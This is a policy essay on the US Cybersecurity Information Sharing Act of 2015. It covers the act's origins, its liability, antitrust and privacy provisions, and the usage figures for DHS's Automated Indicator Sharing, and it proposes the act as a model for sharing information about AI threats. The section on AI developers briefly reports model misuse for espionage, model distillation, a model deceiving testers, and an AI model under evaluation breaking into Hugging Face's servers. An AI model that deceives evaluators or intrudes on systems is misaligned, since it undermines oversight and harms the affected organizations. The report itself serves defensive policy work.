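# The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a Model for Sharing Information about AI Threats

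## What problem was the 2015 law meant to solve?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) is a United States law that shields companies from lawsuits, antitrust claims and public disclosure when they share information about cyberattacks with each other or with the federal government. Sharing is voluntary. Congress wrote it to last ten years, let it lapse in autumn 2025 and again briefly in early 2026, and has since renewed it for months at a time, most recently until December 11, 2026.

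Many people call the law "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency dates from 2018, is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and runs the government's side of the information sharing.

The 2015 Act gives companies a safe harbor for sharing cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, which means they are protected from liability if they meet stated conditions. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify an attack or a weakness, such as a malicious internet address or a method of breaking in. A defensive measure is an action or tool that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat.

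### Target and Home Depot

In January 2014 the retailer Target announced that hackers had posed as one of its contractors and stolen the card details of 40 million shoppers. That April, intruders used a supplier's username and password to enter the network of another retailer, Home Depot. By June they had planted software on the self-checkout lanes that copied customers' card details, and they stole the details of 56 million cards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) noted in its *Cyber Aware Case Study Home Depot* that the two attacks had similar markings. The news site Krebs on Security (2014) reported that the Home Depot malware looked like a new version of the program used on Target. In mid-August, only one of more than two dozen anti-malware tools recognized the Home Depot malware.

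A company in Target's position can, within minutes, give its competitors the internet address to which the malware sends stolen card data and a digital fingerprint of the code. A competitor can then block the address and search its own checkout systems for the file. This information is not enough on its own to protect a company, and ODNI also faulted Home Depot for running security software that it should have upgraded three years earlier. But an earlier victim may be the only one able to describe malware that almost no commercial tool recognizes.

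The security staff would normally want to send the message. The lawyers might tell them not to.

### Why a lawyer might advise silence

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* gives the fullest account of the lawyers' worries. The report, published in March 2015 while several bills were pending in Congress, cites a survey of more than 700 security practitioners. Half of them gave possible liability as the main reason for staying out of a sharing scheme. More than a quarter of IT professionals named worries about competition law.

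Privacy law was one source of doubt. The Wiretap Act restricts the interception of messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act forbids companies that offer email and similar services to the public from disclosing the contents of stored messages. Both let a provider act to protect its own rights or property, but neither clearly lets it act to protect someone else's, which is the purpose of warning a rival. Laws in eight states were stricter, generally requiring both parties to a message to consent to its interception, which in principle meant that the attacker had to consent too.

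For a retailer with an internet address and a file fingerprint, though, the legal risk was small. Neither item reveals what anyone wrote, and the Congressional Research Service thought companies could probably share such data with each other lawfully. The law was less clear about sharing it with the government. The Stored Communications Act also bars public providers from giving the government records about a customer, and lawyers disagreed about whether an attacker's internet address counts as such a record.

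Antitrust law raised a different worry, because agreements between competitors are suspect under it. Courts would probably have judged most sharing arrangements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but no court had ruled on one. Any company that felt wronged, for example because a sharing group had excluded it, could sue and, if it won, collect three times its losses.

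Sharing also leaves a record of what a company knew and when. Customers who sue after a breach have to show that the company could have foreseen the attack. A company would struggle to deny this if it had already described the attack to its peers, or had received their warning and done nothing. The same record could help shareholders who sue a company's directors, as Target's shareholders did after its breach. The Congressional Research Service rated the negligence risk as fairly minimal, partly because courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses. But a lawyer who wants to avoid a lawsuit altogether might still advise against sharing.

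Sharing information with the government brought further risks. Anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, so what a company shared could become public. An earlier law exempted information about "critical infrastructure" (systems vital to the country), but only if the company sent it to a particular office in the Department of Homeland Security with the right certifications. A chain of hardware stores, for example, might well not qualify.

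Companies also feared regulators, perhaps most of all. If a company reported a breach to one agency, another might ask why its defenses were so poor. The standard example was LabMD, a medical laboratory in Georgia. In 2010 a cyber-intelligence company told the government that billing data for nearly 9,000 LabMD patients was accessible on a file-sharing network, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation. The example is imperfect, since LabMD had not reported itself, but it showed that a tip about security could lead to an enforcement case.

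Finally, a company that voluntarily gives a secret to an outsider can lose the law's protection for it. This applies to trade secrets and to legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's dealings with its lawyers confidential. An investigator's report written for the company's lawyers could lose its privilege if the company shared it with outsiders. DHS's own sharing agreements reportedly added to the risk with language that could forfeit intellectual property rights, and a former DHS official said this gave some companies "a lot of heartburn".

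The Congressional Research Service described some of these dangers as more theoretical than actual. But a company could not easily tell which ones were, and sharing information mostly benefited others.

### Companies shared before the law

None of this stopped sharing altogether. In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting critical infrastructure. The White House's *The Clinton Administration's Policy on Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1998) proposed an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, which would gather reports of threats from companies, strip out sensitive details and send the results to industry and government. The private sector would design the ISAC, which would be modeled on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and have no power to regulate or to enforce the law. The same paper ordered studies of the legal obstacles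 to sharing and the liability that companies might incur by it, so officials had identified the problem seventeen years before Congress legislated on it.

The plan for a single center became a plan for one in each industry. The first opened in 1999, and by 2018 the National Council of ISACs (2018) counted 23 member organizations, in fields from banking to water supply. In May 2000 a financial-services ISAC knew about the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but it did not directly alert the agencies concerned. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives this as an example of the harm done by fear of legal consequences. The paper offers no evidence that lawyers held the warning back, and the group may simply have had no routine for passing it on.

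Retailers were late to start sharing information about cyberattacks. *Retailer Group Sets Aside Rivalries to Share Cyber-Attack Information* (Lemos, 2014) reported that nine of them, including Target, announced a sharing center on May 14, 2014. Home Depot was not one of the nine, and intruders were already in its network by then. Still, the retailers were able to set up the center without a new law.

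### The 2014 antitrust statement

A month earlier, the government had tried to remove the antitrust worry without legislation. On April 10, 2014, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission acknowledged in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that lawyers had been warning companies against sharing, but said that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

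Their reasoning was based on what companies send each other. Antitrust enforcers worry when competitors exchange prices, costs, output or business plans, because that makes it easier to collude. A malware signature, or the source address of an attack that floods a website with traffic, does not help competitors fix prices. The Justice Department had taken the same view in October 2000, when the Electric Power Research Institute, an energy-industry nonprofit, asked about a plan to exchange information on threats. The department said that it did not intend to challenge the plan, under which members would not discuss prices, purchasing or future products. As of 2014, this was the only cybersecurity arrangement the department had reviewed.

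The two agencies could say only what they would do, so private companies could still sue, as could plaintiffs under state law. The agencies also conceded that any such analysis is "intensely fact-driven", which made the statement little use to a lawyer who needed a quick answer. Antitrust was also only one of the lawyers' concerns. *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (Braverman, 2014) pointed out that the statement did nothing about liability under privacy laws. *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014), from the law firm Venable, noted that it lacked the safe harbor that had been a main reason for companies to support legislation.

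### The road to December 2015

Congress had been trying to pass an information-sharing law since 2012. That year the House passed the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, known as CISPA, but the Senate took no action on it. The Senate debated a broader bill, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, but twice failed to get enough votes to end debate. The House passed CISPA again in the next Congress, and the Senate again took no action.

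In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, disclosed how much of technology companies' customer data the government could see, and companies grew wary of any scheme for sharing information with it. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in 2014, but the full Senate never voted on it. Late that year Congress confirmed the role of DHS's cybersecurity center as a hub for threat information, but it did not change the liability of companies that might send information there.

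In late November 2014, hackers crippled the systems of Sony Pictures Entertainment and leaked the personal details of thousands of employees. In its report *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence cited this attack and another on the casino company Las Vegas Sands. It considered both an escalation because the attackers had set out to destroy companies' data. The committee said "the specter of litigation" discouraged companies from monitoring their networks and sharing what they found. It approved the bill by 14 votes to 1 in March 2015, and the House passed two related bills in April, by 307 to 116 and 355 to 63.

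Then the bill stalled again. In June news broke that hackers had taken the records of some 4 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Supporters tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015) contains the argument that followed. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had written the bill with Senator Richard Burr, called this a mistake because senators wanted a proper debate. Senator Ron Wyden also objected to the bill itself, calling it a bandaid on a gaping wound and saying it would increase the government's collection of information about Americans. The attempt failed on June 11.

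In a letter of April 2015, printed in the Congressional Record, a group of security professionals and academics told the bill's sponsors that they needed no "new legal authorities" to warn each other about attacks. This was the most awkward evidence for the bill's supporters, because it came from people who did the sharing. The group said that they already exchanged file names, code and fingerprints of malware, and that such data rarely contains anything private. They feared that the bills would let companies send far more than that, harming privacy while doing little for security.

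For the simplest kind of tip, the sort Target might have sent, the letter's reading of privacy law matches that of the Congressional Research Service. The letter does not address concerns about private antitrust suits, regulators or public disclosure. The breaches that drove the debate are weak evidence that legal fears were a serious obstacle to sharing, since none of the bill's supporters showed that a warning withheld on legal advice had caused one of them. In a November 2015 comparison of the rival bills, the Service cautioned that legislation might not make companies much more willing to share. A liability shield does not change security workers' habit of keeping secrets.

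The Senate had already passed its bill on October 27. Congress included the final version in a larger package, the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which the president signed that December, 20 months after the antitrust statement.

### The same remedy for AI developers

AI developers are now in roughly the same position as the retailers in 2014. One company may discover a hostile group or a flaw that also threatens its competitors, but its lawyers may see mostly risk in telling them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the solution is again a law, because guidance from the antitrust agencies would again fall short, since it cannot bind private plaintiffs. The article was written by people who helped shape a bill, introduced in July 2026, that borrows from the 2015 Act. Researchers at CNAS would rather update the 2015 Act itself, because companies cannot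 be sure which AI problems it covers.

"AI threats" is a loose label for what the developers might share. One kind is information about AI misuse, in which a person or group uses a model to do harm. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign. A warning about such a group looks much like an ordinary cyber threat indicator.

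Another kind concerns the theft or copying of models. A thief can steal the model itself, or a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers. The second method is called adversarial distillation when the rival uses it without permission in order to copy the model's abilities. A White House official has said the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this to Anthropic's Fable model. Developers trying to stop it would want to compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of questions.

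Dangerous model behavior is harmful or unauthorized conduct by the model itself, such as deceiving its testers. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model undergoing evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer reporting such behavior to competitors and officials would be disclosing a fault in its own product rather than describing an outside attacker. Competitors might use the information, and officials might act on it.

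## What does the law protect, and on what conditions?

The 2015 Act protects a company that shares either of two kinds of information, for one purpose, after removing certain personal details. A company that does not meet all of these conditions loses the protections but commits no offense under the act. Its lawyers then face the same doubts about sharing that they had before 2015.

The act is codified at sections 1501 to 1510 of title 6 of the US Code. The fullest official account is the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). This guidance does not have the force of law, and in at least one place the departments read the act more generously than its wording seems to allow.

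### What a company may share

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these, alone or in combination:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as odd traffic that seems to be probing a system for weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a security vulnerability, including unusual activity that suggests one exists
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
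- malicious command and control, meaning the remote direction of hijacked computers
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attackers took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, provided no other law forbids disclosing it

This list relies on two further definitions. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its data. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and actions that only violate a consumer terms-of-service or licensing agreement. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. This includes flaws that nobody has exploited yet, so a software publisher can share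 one that it has found in its own product.

The word "necessary" considerably narrows what the law protects. A company with an infected computer can share the malware and the addresses it contacted, but probably not bulk network logs or a copy of the whole hard drive. Background information can qualify if others need it to understand the attack. For example, a company reporting logins at strange hours could also describe the user's normal pattern. Even a victim's name can qualify. If a security firm discovers that hackers have tampered with a supplier's software, it can name the supplier so that customers know to check their systems.

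A defensive measure can be as simple as a firewall rule that blocks a type of malicious traffic. The definition excludes anything that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to someone else's system without their consent. Congress did not want to authorize "hacking back", in which a victim breaks into the attacker's computers.

The company must also share for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability. Whether sharing a fact meets this condition can depend on who shares it and why. The security firm in the last example meets it, but a competitor that spreads the same news to win the supplier's customers does not.

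### Permission to monitor, defend and share

Section 1503 lets companies monitor their systems, operate defensive measures on them, and share or receive indicators and defensive measures. They can also monitor and defend another organization's systems with its written consent. They can share with other companies, state and local governments, and any federal agency. The act covers sharing with an ordinary foreign company but not with a foreign government.

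Each permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a company that meets the conditions no longer has to work out whether the Stored Communications Act treats an attacker's internet address as a customer record. Section 1507 separately overrides state laws that restrict what the act authorizes, so stricter state rules on interception should not block those activities either.

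Brad Karp, then chairman of the law firm Paul, Weiss, pointed out in a 2016 summary that the act leaves existing and future contracts in force, including terms of service. A cloud company that has promised a customer never to discuss its network might therefore break that promise by sharing an indicator. Karp thought lawyers would have to work out how this provision fits with the liability shield.

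### The liability shield

Section 1505 (U.S. Code, *Protection from liability*, 2024) protects a private company from lawsuits over monitoring its systems, or over sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure, as long as it followed the act. Courts must ensure that any such suit is "promptly dismissed".

The shield goes further than the permission in section 1503. A company with only the permission could expect to win a lawsuit eventually, because its conduct was lawful. The shield is supposed to end the lawsuit near the start, before it becomes expensive. The shield does not cover operating defensive measures. If a bank blocks a range of internet addresses and cuts off an innocent business, the bank can argue that section 1503 permitted the block, but it has no right to a prompt dismissal.

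The protection from liability also covers only the monitoring or sharing, not the breach that prompted it, so customers whose data was stolen can still sue a company for poor security. Under section 1505, the act creates no duty to share information, warn anyone or act on a warning. This is some help to a company that ignored a warning, because its customers cannot base a duty on the act. They can still argue that the ordinary law of negligence imposes one.

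The act also doesn't stop those customers from using a shared message as evidence of what the company knew. An older Department of Homeland Security (DHS) program for protecting information about critical infrastructure offers some protection of this kind. DHS and the Department of Justice explain that nobody can directly use information submitted to that program in a civil case without the submitter's consent. A company can send the same information through both programs if it meets the rules of each. But a company that relies on the 2015 act alone still has the paper trail that worried lawyers in 2014.

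No court appears to have interpreted the law's liability protection. The protection might be discouraging lawsuits, because lawyers have little reason to file cases that a judge must dismiss, or perhaps hardly anyone would have sued over a shared internet address even without it.

Either way, nobody knows how quickly a judge would dismiss such a case. The judge would first have to decide whether the company had followed the act, which depends on whether the information was "necessary" to describe a threat and whether someone at the company knew it contained personal details. A plaintiff could argue that both questions need evidence, and gathering evidence is the slow and costly part of a lawsuit.

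Wiley Connect's *CISA 2015*, a law firm's commentary, shows why companies want the statute's protection. It describes a lawsuit over software that records and replays how customers use a website. A federal appeals court found that the recording had not harmed the plaintiff, yet companies facing similar claims still have to pay for long litigation. The 2015 Act would not protect recording customers for marketing, because that lacks a cybersecurity purpose. But monitoring a network for intruders can capture some of the same data, and a company would much rather rely on a statute than on an argument about harm.

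### Competition law

Under section 1503(e), companies do not violate federal or state antitrust law by exchanging indicators for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption also covers companies that help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat, so one bank could lend another its engineers during an attack. Because the exemption is statutory, it binds private plaintiffs and state enforcers, which the 2014 antitrust statement does not.

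Under section 1507(e), the exemption does not allow companies to fix prices, divide up a market, monopolize it or organize a boycott. They also may not exchange information about prices or costs, customer lists or plans for future competition, which most security staff would have no reason to send. The ban on boycotts is harder to apply, because security advice sometimes amounts to telling people to stop using a product. Two companies that independently drop a vulnerable supplier after reading the same warning are probably safe, but the exemption may not cover them if they agree to drop it together. A company shut out of a sharing group might also argue that its exclusion was a boycott.

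The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) lists barriers to sharing in 2023 and 2024. One barrier, reported by the Justice Department, was that some companies still believed sharing could raise antitrust issues. The report gives no examples, so it is hard to tell whether these companies had found a gap in the exemption or were unfamiliar with it.

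### Public records, secrets and regulators

Several other protections apply only when a company shares with the government. Indicators and defensive measures that a company gives to a federal agency are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and similar state and local laws. Unlike the older exemption for critical infrastructure, this one covers companies in any industry.

A company that gives an indicator to the federal government also does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. If the company asks, the government must treat the information as commercial, financial and proprietary. Officials do not have to apply their usual rules about private contacts with people who have a stake in a pending decision. Those rules might otherwise require an agency to put a company's warning on the public record.

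The law protects privilege when a company shares information with the federal government but, as Karp noted, not when it shares with other companies or with state governments. A company therefore risks losing privilege more by sharing an investigator's report written for its lawyers with its own ISAC than with a federal agency. The simplest solution is to extract the technical details from the report and share only those.

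The limit on regulators is the most uncertain of these protections. No federal, state or local government may use shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities," including through an enforcement action. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice read this as a ban on using shared information in any enforcement action against a company. Regulators may still use shared indicators to inform new cybersecurity rules.

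The statute's wording is narrower, and Karp said the word "lawful" needed further analysis. In a case like LabMD's, the Federal Trade Commission could argue that the poor security was itself unlawful, so the protection for lawful activities did not apply. A judge would probably give the departments' reading some weight but would not be bound by it. The ban also applies to the shared information itself, so a regulator that learned the same facts from a newspaper or a subpoena could presumably act on them. In the 2025 inspectors' report, the Justice Department said some companies still thought that cooperating with law enforcement could have regulatory consequences.

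### The DHS channel

Companies can share with any federal agency, but the act gives them a strong reason to start with DHS. Section 1504 required the department to build a single entry point for indicators, which it certified as working in March 2016. CISA (the agency) now runs it. A company can connect to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a system that receives and distributes indicators automatically. It can also submit indicators through a web form, one of the agency's online portals or an email, which needs no special legal wording.

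DHS then passes the information automatically to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. AIS also distributes it to the other participants, and identifies the company that sent it only if the company agrees.

A company that uses this channel gets the liability shield. It generally isn't protected if it goes straight to another agency, even if that agency forwards the message to DHS at once, but there are two exceptions. A company is also protected when it writes directly to its own federal regulator about a threat. And once it has shared an indicator with DHS or its regulator, it can discuss that indicator with any other agency to describe the threat or develop a defense against it.

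The other protections do not depend on the DHS channel:

| Protection | Another company or an ISAC | DHS channel | Another federal agency, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that overrides conflicting laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liability shield | Yes | Yes | Only for the company's own regulator, or to follow up an indicator already shared with DHS or that regulator |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes | Covers dealings between private companies | Covers dealings between private companies |
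| Exemption from public-records laws | Begins if the information reaches a government | Yes | Yes |
| No waiver of privilege or trade secrets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on use by regulators | Begins if the information reaches a government | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment as proprietary information, on request | No | Yes | Yes |

State and local agencies that share information get most of these protections, but not the liability shield or the antitrust exemption. Publicly owned utilities get both because the act counts them as private entities.

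Using the DHS channel does not satisfy any duty to report. A company that must report a breach to a regulator still has to do so in the way the regulator requires, and AIS has no room for the details a regulator would want.

### Removing personal information

Before sharing an indicator, a company must review it and remove any information not directly related to a cybersecurity threat that the company knows, when sharing it, identifies a specific person or is personal information about one. The company can have a person do the review or use software set up for the job.

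The first test is easier for companies to meet than most privacy rules, which often cover any data that someone could link to a person. Under this test, a company has to remove only information it knows to be personal, and if it does not know of any, it can share the indicator unaltered. For the second test, the guidance lists material that is unlikely to relate to a threat, such as health records, personnel files, bank statements, school transcripts and shopping histories.

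Some personal information passes the second test and can stay in. Suppose hackers take over one employee's account at a large corporation and use it to send malicious emails. Other companies cannot block every message from the corporation, so they need that employee's exact address. More often, a general description is enough. A company can say that the attackers targeted "senior management" without naming anyone.

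If a company knowingly leaves in information it should have removed, it loses the liability shield and all the act's other protections for that disclosure. The review requirement does not expressly apply to defensive measures, but a defensive measure can contain an indicator, and the guidance recommends treating both the same way. Companies must also secure the information they share and receive, and respect any lawful restrictions the sender has placed on it.

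### One warning, four recipients

Suppose a bank's employees receive emails that seem to come from its payroll company. A link in the emails leads to a fake login page that collects passwords. The security team has the sender's address, the fake page's address, a malicious attachment and a list of the twelve employees who received the emails. One email also mentions an employee's recent surgery.

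The team keeps the page's address, the attachment and the sender's address. The sender's address contains someone's name, but others need it to block the emails. The team replaces the twelve names with a note that the emails went to staff in the payments department. It also removes the mention of the surgery, but notes that the attackers used medical details to make their emails convincing.

The bank first sends the warning to a rival. The act's permission overrides any conflicting privacy law, the liability shield covers both banks, and the antitrust exemption applies. If the bank asks the rival not to pass the warning on, the rival must comply to keep its own protection. The act does not preserve legal privilege in this case, so the bank should leave out its lawyers' analysis. It should also avoid suggesting that both banks find a new payroll company, which could look like the start of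 a boycott.

Next the bank sends the warning to its ISAC. The same protections apply as when it shared with its rival, because an ISAC is generally a private organization. The bank keeps its liability protection whether or not the ISAC forwards the warning to DHS. If the ISAC forwards it improperly, for example by adding back an employee's name, only the ISAC loses protection. If the ISAC forwards it properly, the exemption from public-records laws and the limit on regulators begin to apply.

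The bank then emails the warning to the agency CISA. The bank now has the liability shield, along with the protections concerning public records, privilege, trade secrets and regulation. The warning will also go automatically to the Justice Department, among others.

Finally, the bank emails an FBI agent to describe the threat. Because it has already sent the indicator to DHS, it can write to the FBI about the same indicator and keep the liability shield. If the email had been its first contact with the government, the bank would have had every protection it had with DHS except that shield.

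In practice, this may matter little to the bank. The act preserves other laws that protect people who report crimes, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Justice say that sharing threat information with law enforcement generally raises no liability issues. A cautious lawyer would still tell the bank to email DHS first, since doing so takes little effort.

### Was it a surveillance law?

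Privacy groups and some technology companies opposed the bill in 2015. Civil liberties groups objected that it was really a surveillance law, under which companies would give the government information about ordinary people without a warrant.

Parts of the final text give this some support. The permission to share overrides every privacy statute. A company has to remove only the personal details it knows about. What it sends to DHS goes automatically to the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, and to the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

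Section 1504 also lets the government use the information for purposes other than cybersecurity. The government can use it to respond to serious threats to children and to specific threats of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm. It can also use the information to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from those specific threats, as well as identity theft, computer fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. If a company shares an indicator to stop an attack, a prosecutor could later use it in a fraud case.

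The sponsors replied that the bill covered a narrow kind of data. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report said that the definition of an indicator limited sharing to attackers' techniques and malware, excluding the sensitive personal and business information on victims' networks. The rule on removing personal information was a second safeguard. The sponsors could also point out that the act makes sharing voluntary and bars the government from withholding indicators from a company because it has declined to send any of its own.

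Voluntary sharing is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the company decides whether to share, not the person whose details are in the file. The law's definition of a cyber threat indicator is a better safeguard, because the government learns almost nothing about anyone except the attacker from a false login page's address or a malware fingerprint. The security professionals' letter of April 2015 showed that the real disagreement was about whether companies would share only such data once they had legal protection for sending more.

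Congress ordered the inspectors general of seven agencies to conduct a joint review every two years. The latest, covering 2023 and 2024, found no known harm to privacy or civil liberties. No agency had received a notice that someone had failed to remove personal information. Another joint review, quoted in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, also found "no known adverse effects".

These findings are reassuring, but the evidence for them is not very strong. On the main privacy questions, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General largely reports what agency officials said. The inspectors tested examples only "as needed", and the report does not give the number tested, although DHS alone received more than ten million indicators and defensive measures in 2024. The lack of notices is also weak evidence, because no one can send a notice until someone spots a name left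 in by mistake, and the person named will usually not know that the file exists.

The inspectors also had to report how often the government had used shared information to prosecute the crimes listed in the act. The Justice Department does not keep count, and officials said that a case may draw on many sources. Senior prosecutors who review computer intrusion cases generally could not recall any in which shared information had served as evidence. This is evidence against the fear that prosecutors would routinely build cases on shared information, at least in computer intrusion cases. It is weaker evidence of how often an indicator gave investigators their first lead, because that would never appear in court.

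## How much was the law used?

Nobody has a full count of how often companies have relied on the 2015 Act. Companies do not have to report when they do, so two banks can swap malware fingerprints by email without any official hearing about it. The government regularly counts only the traffic on Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the DHS system. The number of organizations connected to AIS fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2024, and its yearly traffic has varied between less than 1 million and 12 million indicators.

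### How AIS works

AIS is free. An organization joins by signing an agreement, setting up a server and connecting the server to its security equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

Suppose the bank that received the fake payroll emails wants to report the address of the login page. Its software writes the address in STIX, a standard format for threat information, and sends it to CISA (the agency). A program there checks the report for personal details and passes doubtful cases to an analyst, who removes anything unrelated to the threat.

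The agency then tries to catch mistakes. It keeps a list of addresses it knows to be harmless, so that AIS does not send them out as threats. Since March 2022 it has also attached an "opinion score", which shows whether other sources support the report. A recipient can set its equipment to ignore anything below a certain score.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) describes three collections that participants can draw from. One is for federal agencies, one is open to every participant, and a small one is for organizations that have signed a closer cooperation agreement. New entries reach recipients' servers automatically.

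Some indicators come from classified sources. Analysts strip out the secret parts before release, so a recipient may learn that an address is dangerous without learning why.

### The official figures

DHS's inspector general reviews the agency's work under the act every two years. The table uses the yearly figures from the 2025 review, except for the 2016 indicator count, which comes from the inspector general's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

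| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total participants | Indicators and defensive measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | nearly 180,000 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
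| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

The inspector general examined the decline after 2020 in a September 2024 review. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* reports that the number of indicators fell by 93 percent in two years, largely because one federal agency stopped sending them. The agency, which the inspector general did not name, had "unspecified security concerns" about moving data from its own system to AIS. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the federal collection shrank from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022.

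The inspector general blamed the loss of participants mainly on poor outreach. CISA had no strategy for recruiting organizations that would contribute data, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS and gave no explanation. One major organization learned of AIS only through its own research. CISA had planned an online marketplace to advertise the system, but it reorganized its offices and never opened one. The inspector general repeatedly tried and failed to interview senior officials about this.

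Poor outreach can only be part of the explanation. The number of participants had dropped from 304 to 150 in 2021, before the agency stopped promoting AIS, and those participants already knew about the program. Some may have left because the data was not much use to them, a complaint the inspector general had been hearing since the first review in 2017.

The recovery in 2024 came from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined AIS that March. It added more than 4 million entries to each of the two collections, making up 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. Without those entries, the year's total would have been about 1.5 million.

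The totals also count some indicators twice. In 2018 the agency sent about 4 million indicators to federal bodies and 407,831 to private ones. The published total is the sum of the two, although the federal figure already included the private one. If the 2024 total was calculated the same way, the number of separate indicators that year was closer to 5 million than to 10 million.

Even these figures may be wrong. In its report *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), the DHS Office of Inspector General said it could not confirm the agency's totals for 2019 and 2020. The agency's staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask a contractor to run the query. When they demonstrated the system, they showed the inspectors two conflicting diagrams of where the data went.

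### Few participants contributed

Most AIS participants receive indicators but don't send any. The DHS Office of Inspector General reported that only 2 of 188 participants sent the agency indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018. The inspectors considered this the main obstacle to better data, and the 2025 review still found the agency relying on a small number of partners.

The Congressional Research Service describes AIS as a system that mainly carries indicators from government agencies. By volume, this description fits 2021, when one federal agency supplied about 9 million indicators, but not 2024, when a private platform dominated. That platform passes on data from its own customers, so this one contributor may represent many companies.

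Volume is a poor measure of contribution. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) points out that when a sharing group judges its members by how much they send, members may find it easiest to submit raw output from their security software. Checking and explaining an alert takes staff time but earns the member no extra credit.

### What recipients thought of it

For the 2020 review, inspectors asked 17 participants about the quality of the indicators. Eleven said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do, and five called the program effective or helpful. An internet address with no date or explanation is hard to act on, because attackers change addresses often and an innocent business may now be using the old one.

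Participants made the same complaint to the inspectors for the 2022 review, along with a worse one, that some of the addresses AIS distributed as threats were harmless. The March 2022 upgrade added the opinion score and more room for context, partly in response to such problems. The participants who replied for the 2025 review found AIS useful, but they were only 10 of the 135 that the inspectors approached, and none was a federal agency.

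In 2017 and 2018 the agency had no staff dedicated to AIS, and its manager spent half her time on the program in the first year and a fifth in the next. By 2025 the system cost about $1 million a month to run, and the DHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the agency weigh the costs and benefits of keeping it.

Other federal departments also had doubts. The Treasury's main security center chose not to use AIS. It collected DHS's indicators from AlienVault, a public threat exchange, and told inspectors that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after attackers had been active. The Justice Department received 184,310 indicators and defensive measures through AIS in 2023. In 2024 it received 123,172 indicators, a third fewer, although the official total rose almost tenfold that year. The Commerce Department did not keep count.

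These details come from the joint review for 2023 and 2024, in which the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General nevertheless concluded that sharing had improved. Government Executive's *Watchdog finds 'sufficient' cyber threat sharing at agencies, but barriers remain* (2024) reported that the previous joint review reached a similar conclusion about sharing within the government in 2021 and 2022. AIS lost most of its indicators in those years. The joint reviews largely check whether agencies have suitable procedures and follow them, so an agency can pass while exchanging very little information.

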